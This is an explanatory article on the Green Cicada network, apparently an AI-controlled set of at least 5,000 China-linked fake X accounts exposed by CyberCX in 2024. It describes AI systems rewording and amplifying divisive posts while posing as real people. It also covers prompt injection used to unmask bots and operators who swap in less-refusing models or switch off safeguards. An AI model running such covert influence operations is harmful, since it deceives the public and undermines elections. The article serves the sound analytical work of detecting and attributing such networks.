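# The Green Cicada network: AI-run, China-linked accounts on X before the 2024 US election

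## What the network was and how it was found

Green Cicada was a network of at least 5,000 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter). An AI system almost certainly controlled the accounts as a group. The Australian security company CyberCX made the network public in *Green Cicada Network* (2024), an intelligence update released on 13 August, twelve weeks before the US presidential election. The accounts engaged mostly with American politics, but also with disputes in Australia, the United Kingdom, western Europe, India and Japan. CyberCX strongly associated the controlling system with China, and thought the network was unlikely to have much political effect in its current state.

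CyberCX sells cyber security and cloud services to businesses and public bodies and has about 1,400 staff. It is the largest company of its kind in Australia and New Zealand, according to *Katherine Mansted*, the ANU National Security College's profile of the executive who heads CyberCX's intelligence work. In a press release on 14 August, CyberCX (2024) presented the same findings in firmer language. The update says an AI system is "almost certainly" in control of the accounts, while the press release says the network "is controlled" by one. Some retellings repeated the firmer wording. Two days after the press release, D'Souza (2024), a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote without qualification of accounts "controlled by a China based LLM".

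CyberCX made three judgements about the network with different degrees of confidence, using terms that analysts treat as a rough scale. It judged that the accounts were "almost certainly" under the common control of an AI system, which leaves little room for doubt. It called the network "likely", meaning more probable than not, to be a capability still in development or under experiment. It considered it only "plausible", meaning that it could well be so, that the operators were preparing for the November election. News coverage of the network came from this last judgement, the weakest of the three.

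### Fake accounts and the work of running them

An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why. For example, an account that presents itself as an Ohio voter is inauthentic if an office abroad writes its posts. An account can be anonymous without being inauthentic, as when a nurse posts their own views on hospital funding under a nickname. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion, in this case by people who hide who they are. CyberCX calls this an "information operation".

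Such operations usually find real grievances and existing divisions and exploit them, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, which draws on her years of analysing these networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Her example from the United States is race and policing, which Americans were in conflict over well before Russian trolls joined the argument. An operation of this kind therefore needs a steady supply of posts that resemble those of real participants in a dispute.

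People used to have to write the posts for such networks. They had to follow the news in the target country, write in its idiom, and vary the wording between accounts, because a search easily finds thousands of accounts posting the same sentence. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes text in reply to instructions, takes over most of this work. It can produce a hundred versions of an opinion as easily as one, and its operator doesn't need to know the language well. In a television report from the day of the release, available on Dailymotion, Australian officials said AI is particularly useful to operators who do not speak English and want to target Western democracies.

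CyberCX thought one person could have developed the system behind Green Cicada, and that it could have run on high-end consumer hardware, but did not claim to have found such a person. A separate network gives an idea of the output involved. In *digital yard signs*, a Clemson University report, Linvill and Warren (2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used LLMs to reply to real users about American elections. Those accounts made more than 130,000 posts between March and the end of September 2024, or more than 600 a day. A team of human writers could keep up that pace, but they would have to be paid and work in shifts.

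Influence operations vary in how much of the work they leave to software. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, likely in China, who asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in the voices of various Americans, which then went out on several platforms. Software did more in the campaigns that American officials described to the press in the autumn of 2026. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reports that AI agents (programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own) opened the fake accounts in these campaigns and filled them with posts. Green Cicada, as CyberCX understood it, was an early case between these two, a system that chose material, wrote posts and published them across thousands of accounts with so little human oversight that this led to its discovery.

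### From the May malfunction to the August report

In May 2024 CyberCX's researchers noticed a cluster of accounts on X that had begun to malfunction. According to CyberCX's press release, the accounts were all posting the same AI-generated response. CyberCX calls posts of this kind malformed outputs, meaning posts that reveal how an account is run, such as an error message, a stock AI reply or a piece of an instruction. A person would not paste a chatbot's error message into a political argument, but a program that doesn't check what it publishes will post one from every account it runs. The repeated text let the researchers link accounts that had nothing else visibly in common.

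They kept watching through June and July. Drawing on CyberCX's findings, Apostol (2024) reported in *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign* that the malformed outputs became less frequent during this time, which suggests that somebody was maintaining the system and correcting its faults. Activity also rose sharply in July.

A gunman shot and wounded Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, and Joe Biden gave up his candidacy on July 21. At the end of the month, DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) described how other accounts that researchers tied to China had exploited both events. The rise in Green Cicada's activity that month has at least two possible explanations. The operators may have increased the system's activity with the election in mind, a possibility CyberCX raised. Or the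 system, which draws on divisive posts by real people, may have found many more of them in July. The timing fits both explanations, so the increase is weak evidence of a plan to interfere in the election.

Even after the increase, most of the accounts were dormant when CyberCX published. It gave no figure for the active ones, but if the network had 5,000 accounts, fewer than 2,500 were active. Dormancy is one reason CyberCX judged that the network was likely in development. A dormant account can still be useful to its owner. DFRLab noted that vendors charge more for older accounts than for new ones. It described an account from another network that dated from 2011, had once reposted technology news, and became active again in April 2024, posting Chinese political narratives. An idle account may have failed, or its owner may be keeping it as a spare or as stock that gains value with age, and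 it is hard to tell which from outside.

D'Souza wrote that the accounts first appeared in July 2024, but that date is wrong. CyberCX had already found them in May, and D'Souza's own two examples of suspected Green Cicada accounts dated from June 2023. The network's activity surged in July 2024. It is not known when the operators began to assemble the network, but if those two accounts belonged to it, some of its accounts were more than a year old by the time of the report.

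### What the accounts did

CyberCX inferred the system's design from its behaviour and from patterns in the malformed outputs. The accounts appeared to have two main tasks. They reworded real users' posts and published them as new posts or replies, and they amplified divisive posts by real people by liking, replying to and reposting them.

In an invented example of the first task, a resident writes: "Two million for a new fountain and the library roof still leaks. Unbelievable." The system picks up the post and has the LLM reword it, and a fake account publishes the result: "So there's money for a fountain but none to keep the rain off the library books? This council has lost the plot." The second post makes the same complaint in almost entirely different words. A search for the first post would not turn up the second, and anyone who saw both would take them for the views of two annoyed residents.

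CyberCX calls this laundering because, as with money, the process hides where an opinion came from by passing it through other hands. It also spares the operator the hardest part of the job, which is working out what Americans or Australians are currently angry about. Real users have already written it down, in the right idiom and with the right local references.

The subjects show how closely the system could follow the news. CyberCX listed the following:

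- Vice President Kamala Harris, whom some posts criticised and others supported;
- the integrity of American elections, including voter ID requirements, and the process by which parties nominate a presidential candidate;
- Australian domestic disputes over nuclear energy, corruption allegations against the CFMEU (a construction union) and the Labor government's immigration policies;
- Australia's relationship with China;
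- the riots in the United Kingdom.

The last item gives a rough measure of the network's speed. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2024)* (2024), a monthly bulletin from the cyber security service of the EU institutions, reports that the British unrest followed the stabbing of young children in Southport on 29 July. CyberCX's update appeared fifteen days after the stabbing, so the network had taken up a new subject, in a country that was not its main target, within about two weeks. A system that rewords existing material can do this more easily than human writers, who must first learn what the argument is about.

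The accounts took both sides. The press release states this explicitly about Harris, and HRCareer's *disinfo network exposed*, an Australian news digest, also reports that CyberCX found no preference for one political camp. Katherine Mansted, CyberCX's executive director of cyber intelligence, saw this as strategy. She said in the press release that Chinese operations had historically promoted views favourable to the Communist Party, but had begun to move towards a style she associated with Russia, which deepens polarisation by amplifying opposed views at once. Two weeks earlier, DFRLab had described a similar shift in Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts, from reposting pro-China narratives to seeking out and exploiting existing quarrels.

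Mansted's reading is reasonable, but the accounts could have behaved this way without any intent to divide Americans. A program set up to find heated political posts and reword them will produce posts on both sides of every question, because its source posts take both sides. This would happen even if its owner only wanted to test the software. The choice of divisive subjects is better evidence of intent than the even spread of opinions about them, and CyberCX did think the system was designed, at least in part, for politically divisive material. Nobody could say whom Green Cicada was meant to help or hurt. Linvill and Warren could say this of the Clemson network because its accounts posed as conservatives and attacked particular candidates.

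The accounts were unevenly disguised. The two that D'Souza examined posted AI-generated images and replies on geopolitics and American domestic affairs, but their profile pictures were ordinary photographs taken from Russian websites, which anyone could trace to their source. An AI-generated face would have been harder to detect. Two suspected accounts are a small sample of 5,000, but the carelessness fits a system that its operators were still developing.

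### How many accounts

CyberCX reported in both of its August publications that the network had "at least 5,000" accounts. The figure is a minimum because it covers only the accounts that the researchers could identify, and an account that never malfunctioned or never posted would have been difficult to connect to the rest. CERT-EU and Apostol kept the words "at least", but the Australian news story *Grim Claim on China's Plan for Australia* (2024) changed the minimum to an estimate of "some 5000".

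Online reference works also give a higher figure of more than 8,000 accounts, citing a National Security News story of 26 August 2024. That figure is not in the key points of CyberCX's update or in the press release, and its basis is unclear. It is consistent with CyberCX's minimum of 5,000 and may come from a wider count of suspected accounts, but CyberCX's figure is preferable because the higher one has no known source.

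CyberCX also ranked the network, by number of accounts, among the largest ever publicly exposed. This is only loosely true, because Twitter disclosed far larger networks in 2019 and 2020, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*. In 2019 the company named 936 core accounts that targeted the Hong Kong protests and suspended around 200,000 more in a spam network attached to them. In 2020 it disclosed 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifier accounts. In August 2026 X announced about 200,000 more suspected Chinese accounts, of which only about 200 had posted about American data centres, the subject that made the headlines, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

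Green Cicada is larger than the core of the 2019 operation but about a fortieth the size of the spam network around that core, so its rank by size depends on whether one counts the spam accounts. CyberCX also wrote that Green Cicada "may be" the first significant China-related operation with generative AI at its core. That claim depends on how well the evidence ties the accounts to an LLM and the LLM to China.

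## The evidence for AI control and for a link to China

CyberCX had a stronger case about how the accounts were controlled than about who was behind them. The company was almost certain that an LLM system controlled the accounts as a group. It thought the system likely used a Chinese-language model, and it reported links to a Chinese AI company and a researcher affiliated with a Chinese university. It did not claim that the Chinese state ran the network, though some retellings gave that impression.

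### One AI system

Malformed outputs had already exposed an AI-run network on the same platform a year earlier. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes the "fox8" botnet, a group of 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The researchers looked for posts that accidentally revealed the use of AI and checked the results by hand, which matters because real people also post phrases like "as an AI language model", usually as a joke. The fox8 accounts also followed one another in a dense cluster, a sign of common control that did not depend on the errors.

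Green Cicada's errors also became rarer over the summer. Thousands of unrelated people using chatbots carelessly would have no reason to improve at the same time. One maintainer fixing one program would produce this pattern, but so would a company that sells bot software to many customers, since all their accounts would make the same mistakes until the company issued an update. The accounts' subjects make many separate customers less likely. DFRLab found that vendors on X offer accounts for sports, entertainment or cryptocurrency audiences. Software reposts each community's material from these accounts until they are sold. Green Cicada's accounts posted about the same political disputes, which suggests one owner, though that owner could still have been a vendor.

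Errors can also show how a system works. For example, a program might fetch a real user's post, insert it into an instruction to the LLM and publish the reply. If the fetching step fails, the LLM is told to reword a post it hasn't received, so it asks for the missing text. Anyone who sees that reply on X can work out that the system rewords other people's posts. But a part of the system that always worked would leave no such trace, so CyberCX was less sure what the system was for than that it used an LLM.

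Other evidence came from X users who provoked the accounts. A prompt injection is text that an outsider sends to an AI system to make it depart from its operator's instructions. It can work because the LLM receives the operator's instructions and the outsider's message as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell which to obey. By July 2024 the technique was familiar enough for NBC News to run a story about finding bots with four words. Linvill and Warren cite the story in their Clemson report.

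D'Souza gave examples of suspected Green Cicada accounts returning a stock response that identified them as AI after users asked them to "react" or wrote "I leave it to your discretion". D'Souza called these prompt injections, but neither phrase tells the model to ignore anything. It seems more likely that the responses were malformed outputs, produced when a model meant to answer political posts received a vague remark from an outsider and defaulted to a chatbot's standard introduction.

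Either way, an LLM wrote those replies, but they don't show that the accounts belonged to Green Cicada, because X had other LLM-run political networks that summer. An injection also works only on accounts that answer people. The accounts in the Clemson network never responded to replies, so the method would have missed all of them.

"Almost certainly" is fair for the accounts that malfunctioned together. The evidence is weaker for any account that CyberCX included for other reasons, such as behaving like the rest.

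### A Chinese-language model

CyberCX's update referred to the "likely use of a Chinese-language LLM system". The next day's press release omitted "likely", as did trade-press stories such as *5,000 AI-Controlled Fake X Accounts Linked to China Disinformation Campaign*. CyberCX's key points do not name the model. "Chinese-language" could mean a model trained mainly on Chinese text or a system whose instructions were in Chinese. Either would suggest that the developer reads Chinese.

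In February 2026, the Australian news site Crikey reported that some Green Cicada accounts had accidentally posted a text that opened with the words "As an AI language model" and said that the writer "must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government". Crikey described this text as part of the accounts' instructions, and wrote that there was strong evidence that somebody had instructed the network to promote pro-China narratives. The article, which the forum user Deceptichum reposted, was about a similar network that researchers at Clemson University had identified, and mentioned Green Cicada as background.

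The wording fits a reply better than an instruction. People who write instructions for an LLM usually address it as "you" and give it a job. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, used instructions that begin "You are an expert interviewer" and "You are a strict JSON-only classifier". The leaked line is in the first person, sets no task, and opens with the phrase that chatbots of the period typically used when declining a request. An operator who wants an account to pass for an American voter also has little reason to tell the model that it is an AI.

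Developers of Chinese models, on the other hand, had a legal reason to train them to answer this way. According to the technology news site The Decoder, guidelines that China issued in the summer of 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security review, which includes checking the system's political statements. Four large models, from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 Group, had passed an official compliance assessment by the end of that year, some months before Green Cicada's accounts began to malfunction. A program that repeatedly sends political arguments to such a model will sometimes get a refusal.

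Tests of later Chinese models found behaviour of this kind. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model refuses completely, from "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. It also reports that DeepSeek R1's restrictions persist across languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its output. The developer therefore probably built the restrictions into the model itself, not only into a filter on the online service, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when models do not comply with a political request in English, they typically refuse openly, while in Chinese they more often fail to comply without saying so. Green Cicada posted in English, so an open refusal would be the expected failure. Chatbots can also recite official language without refusing anything.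 *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three Chinese chatbots that repeated the Communist Party's account of Chinese democracy as if from a script.

Crikey's reading could still be right. The quoted sentence was only the beginning of the leaked text, and the rest may have contained a task. An LLM can also restate its instructions in the first person, so it might have produced this sentence if an operator had told it to follow Beijing's guidelines. But the stock reply is the simpler explanation. It would show that the model was built to Chinese rules, but not what the operator wanted. If anything, it would mean that the model's training had interfered with what the operator was trying to do.

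The use of a Chinese model does not show that the operator is Chinese. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel all used freely downloadable Chinese models in campaigns that American officials described in the autumn of 2026. Most of those operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from helping. Conversely, the operators that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used an American chatbot and were likely in China.

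The choice of model was probably more informative in early 2024 than it is now. Capable English-language models were already free to download, so a developer in Tehran or Moscow writing posts for Americans had little reason to choose a Chinese one, whereas someone who worked with Chinese models every day had an obvious reason to use what they knew. The model is therefore moderately good evidence that the developer spoke Chinese, but poor evidence of who they worked for.

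### The researcher linked to Tsinghua and Zhipu AI

CyberCX's most specific evidence was the system's reported links to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing and with Zhipu AI, which CyberCX called a prominent Chinese AI company. Zhipu began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua, so it isn't unusual for one person to have ties to both.

CyberCX's key points do not explain what these links consisted of, but they mention gaps in the system's operational security, the precautions operators take to avoid leaving traces. HRCareer gives a fuller account, in which the network "is thought to have been developed" by a researcher who worked at a Beijing AI company and had earlier studied at Tsinghua. It mentions the university and the company only as places where the researcher had studied and worked.

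The strength of such a link depends on the evidence behind it. If the system contained code that the researcher had written, a stranger might have copied it, because AI researchers routinely publish their code. The link would be much harder to explain innocently if the researcher's own login or server was running the accounts. CyberCX considered the system as a whole "strongly associated" with China, which suggests that it had more evidence than some shared code, but the word "links" could describe either case.

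Even a firm link to the researcher would not implicate Zhipu or Tsinghua, because an employee can build something in their own time without the employer knowing. Showing that the company was involved would require evidence that it supplied money, computers or working time, or that a manager knew about the project. CyberCX's key points and press release contain no such claim.

Neither Zhipu, Tsinghua nor the Chinese government is known to have replied publicly to the report on Green Cicada. In two similar cases, Chinese officials rejected the accusations in general terms without addressing the evidence. When Microsoft described a suspected Chinese network that used AI to try to influence American voters in 2023, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called such claims "full of prejudice and malicious speculation", Dawn reported. The embassy responded to OpenAI's findings in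 June 2026 by opposing "groundless attacks or slander", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Data Centers, Trump Tariff Criticism"... Evidence Emerges of China Using ChatGPT*.

The claim about the researcher grew as others repeated it. On the day of the release, an Australian television report said a Beijing AI business was understood to have generated the accounts, which shifted the claim from an employee to the company. HRCareer had described Tsinghua as a university with ties to the People's Liberation Army and Chinese intelligence. Three weeks after the release, CERT-EU described the company as having those ties, and said CyberCX believed one of the company's employees had established the network.

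By October, the claims were no longer hedged either. Intel 471's *How Adversaries Try to Interfere with the U.S. Election* (2024) stated that a former Tsinghua student "controlled and coordinated" the system. It also listed Green Cicada among campaigns with strong links to their countries' intelligence and security services, on the grounds that the network had close ties to Tsinghua, which has close ties to the military. But Tsinghua has tens of thousands of students, and the same reasoning would link any graduate's side project to those services.

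### Who was behind it

CyberCX wrote that amplifying divisive content in democracies was "consistent with China's information operation playbook". An Australian news story from the same week, *Grim Claim on China's Plan for Australia*, noted that the company had not directly tied the network to the Chinese government, although the rest of the story was about a Chinese "information war".

The argument for a Chinese state operation rests largely on Mansted's point that Beijing was adopting the Russian practice of amplifying all sides. A year before CyberCX's release, Recorded Future (2023), an American threat-intelligence company, also judged that China was likely adopting and adapting Russian methods. An even-handed operation also fits what analysts told Fortune (2024), that China saw little advantage in backing either presidential candidate and wanted to undermine confidence in American elections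 in general. The analysts added that China concentrated on issues important to Beijing, such as American policy towards Taiwan. CyberCX's list of subjects does not include Taiwan, though it does include Australia's relationship with China.

Mansted's argument makes a Chinese state operation plausible but does not show that this was one. Posts on both sides of American quarrels would be unsurprising from a Chinese ministry, a Russian one, or a program that simply collects heated arguments, so they don't favour any of these explanations. If a match of style were enough, Russia would be a strong candidate, since Mansted herself called the style Russian, and the two suspected accounts that D'Souza examined had taken their profile photographs from Russian websites. The links to the researcher and the model do point to China, but to a developer rather than the state.

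CyberCX rated the idea of a single developer with a high-end home computer only as "possible", its weakest judgement, and raised it to show how low the barriers had become. Simple arithmetic supports the idea. The Clemson network published a little over 600 posts a day. A home computer that generates 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second could write 600 posts of 50 tokens each in about 17 minutes, and ten times as many in under three hours. In 2023, Zhipu had released a small model, ChatGLM-6B, that can run on a consumer graphics card, though it is unclear whether Green Cicada used it. Obtaining thousands of accounts and keeping X from noticing them would have taken more effort than writing the posts.

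Earlier operations needed far more people. DiResta told Lawfare in a podcast that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the best-known troll accounts of the 2010s, relied heavily on human operators. An operation with a payroll and offices probably has an organisation behind it. When one person can do the work, the operation's scale is little evidence of who is paying for it, or whether anyone is. A single developer may still be working for the state, as an employee or a contractor.

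Direct control by a Chinese government body would explain the network's political subjects and steady repairs. It fits less well with the traces that led to an individual researcher and with the error messages the system published for weeks. But such careless errors do not rule out government control. Ella Murray of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub told Crikey that many earlier Chinese propaganda accounts had given themselves away through grammatical errors and poor translation.

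A contractor would explain more of the evidence. The unnamed intelligence source in *Grim Claim on China's Plan for Australia* said that Beijing uses a network of private companies so that it can deny responsibility, and compared them to Wagner, the Russian mercenary company. Jorge Conde, who studies Chinese information warfare at the Australian National University, made a similar argument in the same story. Both described a general practice and offered no evidence about Green Cicada. The practice is well supported, though. Zhang, Hoja and Latimore (2023), in *Gaming public opinion*, a US State Department-funded report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined connections between Chinese influence operations and the security company Qi An Xin. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) described two campaigns. OpenAI believed the users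 behind one had links to a Chinese government contractor, but could not directly attribute the other.

A contractor might build a prototype, have it post about current news, and show the results to a client. A private or research experiment would look much the same to outsiders. Someone who works on language models might want to find out whether a program can run thousands of convincing accounts, and politics provides plenty of material for the test. Someone selling accounts might use the same program to make them look active. Dormancy is also consistent with selling accounts. DFRLab reported in *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) that the spambots active in May had all been created in April, and it thought the operators had let them age to avoid detection. The main evidence against an innocent experiment is CyberCX's judgement that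 the developer designed the system, at least in part, to launder politically divisive narratives. A researcher interested only in the technology could have chosen a less harmful subject.

The published evidence best fits a prototype that one person or a small team in China built, possibly for a client. A government body may have paid for it or hoped to use it, but CyberCX's published findings can be explained without one. To determine whether a client or government body was involved, an investigator would need payment records, messages between the developer and a client, or a record of who chose the subjects.

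X had login and device records for the Green Cicada accounts that outside researchers lacked. DiResta says platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts that her team at Stanford could not. Such data can show where an operator works and which accounts share a machine, but it may not reveal who directs the operator. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described operators who called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and who asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI had their ChatGPT conversations but could not establish which institution they worked for.

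## X's response and the network's reach in 2024

According to Apostol's summary of CyberCX's full report, X took sporadic action against individual Green Cicada accounts but no systemic action, even where accounts were overtly linked.

Spam filters that judge accounts one at a time would produce this pattern. They suspend an account that breaks a rule, such as posting too fast, and leave the related accounts alone. To remove a network, somebody at the platform has to notice that one operator runs the accounts. The connection should not have been hard to notice among the accounts that malfunctioned in May, because a search for their shared text would have found them as a group.

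In CyberCX's press release (2024), Mansted said that the network highlighted gaps in X's "willingness and ability" to detect and respond to disinformation. CyberCX's observations could mean either that X couldn't find the accounts or that it left them up after somebody had pointed them out. CyberCX doesn't mention in its press release or key points whether it gave X a list of accounts before publishing.

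X appears never to have commented publicly on Green Cicada, and there is no public record of what became of the accounts after August 2024. Its closest statement came two months later, about a different network. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, had found nearly 1,200 apparently pro-Russian accounts on X, some of which had escaped moderation for up to 15 years. AFP's *X says 'alert' to manipulation efforts after pro-Russia bots report* (2024) quotes a spokesman saying that the safety team "remains alert" to manipulation. The spokesman did not address the group's findings, but added that X had suspended more than 460 million accounts for manipulation and spam in the first half of the year. That total includes all kinds of spam, so it doesn't show how X dealt with political networks.

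### How X's practice had changed

Twitter, as X was called until 2023, used to publish data on the influence operations it removed. In June 2020 it added 32,242 accounts from Chinese, Russian and Turkish operations to a public archive and shared the data with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the Stanford Internet Observatory (Twitter, 2020). DiResta writes that the Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such removals and of influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Twitter released six more datasets to researchers on 26 October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company the next day. DiResta writes that cooperation between platforms and researchers collapsed within months, and that X did not publicly announce another such removal until August 2026.

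By February 2024, X had gone months without attending the biweekly meetings where social media companies shared information about fake accounts, participants told The Washington Post. The newspaper checked 150 X accounts that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had publicly named as inauthentic in 2023, and found 136 still on the platform. Others had also withdrawn from this work. The US government had stopped warning platforms about foreign campaigns in July 2023, after a court restricted its contacts with them, and other technology companies had laid off staff who worked on misinformation.

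X seems to have responded more to press coverage than to Meta's list. Meta named 90 of the accounts on 30 November 2023, and X had removed four of them by 16 February, when the Post's article appeared. About twelve days later, X suspended 81 more, according to Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024). The Stanford researchers acknowledged that X might have disagreed with Meta's findings, been unable to confirm them, or chosen a response that outsiders could not see. Disagreement seems unlikely, since X eventually suspended nearly all of the accounts. CyberCX's report also attracted press coverage, but no outsider appears to have later counted the surviving accounts.

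X responded better to a Russian network that the US Justice Department exposed in July 2024, a month before CyberCX's release. According to the department, an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT organised the development of software that created and ran fake personas, many of them supposedly American. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the organisation that used it. The FBI searched 968 accounts on X and seized two domains that supplied the email addresses used to register them. X had found and suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted, and it voluntarily suspended the rest.

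X could therefore detect at least part of an AI-assisted network on its own. It also had more help in the Russian case, because court documents identified every account and named a government as the sponsor, whereas CyberCX, a private company, had not attributed the Green Cicada network to a state. Even a criminal case did not always lead X to act. The Post found an account still active ten months after US prosecutors had quoted its posts in a complaint about a propaganda unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. Reporters had identified the account by matching the text of two posts, which X could also have done.

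### What anyone measured

CyberCX judged that Green Cicada, as it stood in August, was unlikely to be effective for political influence. Its key points and press release included no audience figures to support this judgement, but the judgement fits the fact that most accounts were dormant and the active ones contained errors. CyberCX's chief strategy officer, Alastair MacGibbon, nevertheless called the network "a weapon" in the press release, which also described what it might do at full capacity.

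The number of accounts in an influence operation shows how much its operators have built, and the number of posts shows how much they use those accounts. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen. Engagement (likes, replies and reposts) indicates reach only when it comes from real users. To detect a change in opinion or votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not.

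CyberCX's key points and press release give the number of Green Cicada accounts but no figures for views or engagement. They mention a sharp rise in activity in July but not the number of posts before or after it. Nobody appears to have studied whether the network changed any opinions or votes.

The fake accounts' engagement figures would in any case have missed how much the network amplified real people's posts. If its likes and reposts led X to show a real user's post to more people, the extra views would appear on that post, and the fake accounts would still seem to have no audience. X could have estimated this effect from its own data. Outside researchers had little chance of doing so, because X had restricted access to its data and charged heavily for what remained, as AFP's *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* reports.

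No published research shows the increase that CyberCX thought plausible before the November election. Researchers looking for networks of this kind on X that autumn found others. On election day, DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) described AI-run accounts that had revealed themselves by posting that they were OpenAI's language model. A large, clumsy surge by Green Cicada would probably have attracted attention too.

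A quieter increase could have gone unnoticed. CyberCX had found the network through its errors, which were becoming rarer, and expected that a more mature version would be extremely difficult for anyone but X to detect. The operators may also have abandoned the accounts after CyberCX exposed them, which was the company's stated aim in publishing. The lack of a documented surge is therefore moderate evidence that no large surge occurred, but only weak evidence about whether the operators had planned one.

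### Large networks with small audiences

Earlier removals show that the number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of its reach. Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes the removal that year of a network of 4,789 Facebook accounts that originated in China and targeted the United States, almost the same number as Green Cicada's known minimum. Both figures are about a fifth of the 23,750 accounts at the core of the Chinese network that Twitter removed in 2020.

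The 2020 network had almost no audience. Its core accounts posted 348,608 tweets, or about 15 each, and most had fewer than ten followers, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020). Twitter said the operators had designed the amplifier accounts to make posts seem to have been viewed more often, so high view counts can come from the operation itself.

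Networks that wrote for Americans did little better. DiResta and her colleagues analysed six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent received no likes. The most successful tweet received 31,303 engagements, so a few posts can account for much of an operation's total engagement. DiResta cautions that evidence of a network's effort does not show that it had an impact.

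Two networks from the 2024 campaign can be compared more closely with Green Cicada. The first was a small part of Spamouflage, which Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, attributes with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) identifies 15 Spamouflage accounts on X that posed as Americans or as US-focused activists. The accounts had American flags and soldiers in their profiles, reposted real users' political posts, and criticised both Biden and Trump, though Biden more often. Graphika connected them to Spamouflage because they shared each other's posts and the wider network's cartoons.

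The accounts' operators put some work into the personas. One account, which posed as an anti-war activist, returned after three weeks of silence and said it had suffered a "depression relapse". Another claimed to belong to a journalism student with "no home in America", and once posted a line in Chinese about a water and electricity bill. The accounts still did not gain significant traction in real communities discussing the election.

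The exception was on TikTok, where a Spamouflage persona called Harlan Report posted short, captioned clips of American news footage. One that mocked Biden received 1.5 million views. The persona had presented itself on X as a New York veteran and later as a Republican influencer in Florida. In another Chinese network, an account that posed as a Trump supporter repeated a false story from RT, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones reposted it, and people viewed it hundreds of thousands of times, according to DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024). Neither success depended on having thousands of accounts. There is no record of Green Cicada reaching a comparable audience.

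The other network, the at least 686 AI-run accounts that Linvill and Warren described, resembled Green Cicada more closely. Its posts sometimes leaked the LLM's instructions. The accounts first used an OpenAI model. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, which its developer had tuned to refuse fewer requests. They used the developer's recommended instructions, which tell the model that a kitten will die each time it disobeys. Linvill and Warren worked this out from posts that mentioned the kittens. The accounts also replied to posts about sports, probably to look more like ordinary users.

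Linvill and Warren counted 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes for the whole network by mid-September, or about one engagement for every 23 of its more than 130,000 posts. The accounts had an average of about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but they posted only in other people's threads, where readers still saw them. A typical post had several dozen views. If the average was around 40, the network's posts got very roughly five million views in total. Some of those views will have come from people who saw many of the posts or scrolled past without reading.

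The network posted more than 1,200 times about the Republican Senate primary in Ohio, supporting Frank LaRose, and more than 2,800 times about a congressional primary in Arizona, supporting Blake Masters. Both men lost. The posts' reach was not enough to win either race, but their effect is unknown because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them. Linvill and Warren thought the network was possibly a domestic American campaign, so it is evidence of what AI-written replies can achieve rather than of Chinese operations in particular.

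Green Cicada's engagement rate was ordinary for fake accounts. In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, researchers at the American technology company Two Six Technologies used machine learning to identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They found that the typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. At that rate, 10,000 posts would bring in between 200 and about 3,300 likes, replies and reposts, some from other fake accounts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post.

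These figures are only a loose guide to Green Cicada. Two Six Technologies counted accounts that at least sometimes shared openly pro-China or pro-Russia material, and excluded those that posted only about another country's politics. Most of the subjects CyberCX listed for Green Cicada would fall outside that definition. Still, the low rates across so many networks make it unlikely that Green Cicada's half-finished accounts had a large audience of their own.

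### China's aims in the election

Two weeks before CyberCX's release, American intelligence agencies judged that China "probably does not plan to influence the outcome" of the presidential race, according to the *Election Security Update* (2024) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), they judged that China was focused on "down-ballot" races, those below the presidency. A month later, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) added that China was targeting congressional candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. DFRLab named four Republican members of Congress among the targets, including Marco Rubio and Michael McCaul, a supporter of arms sales to Taiwan.

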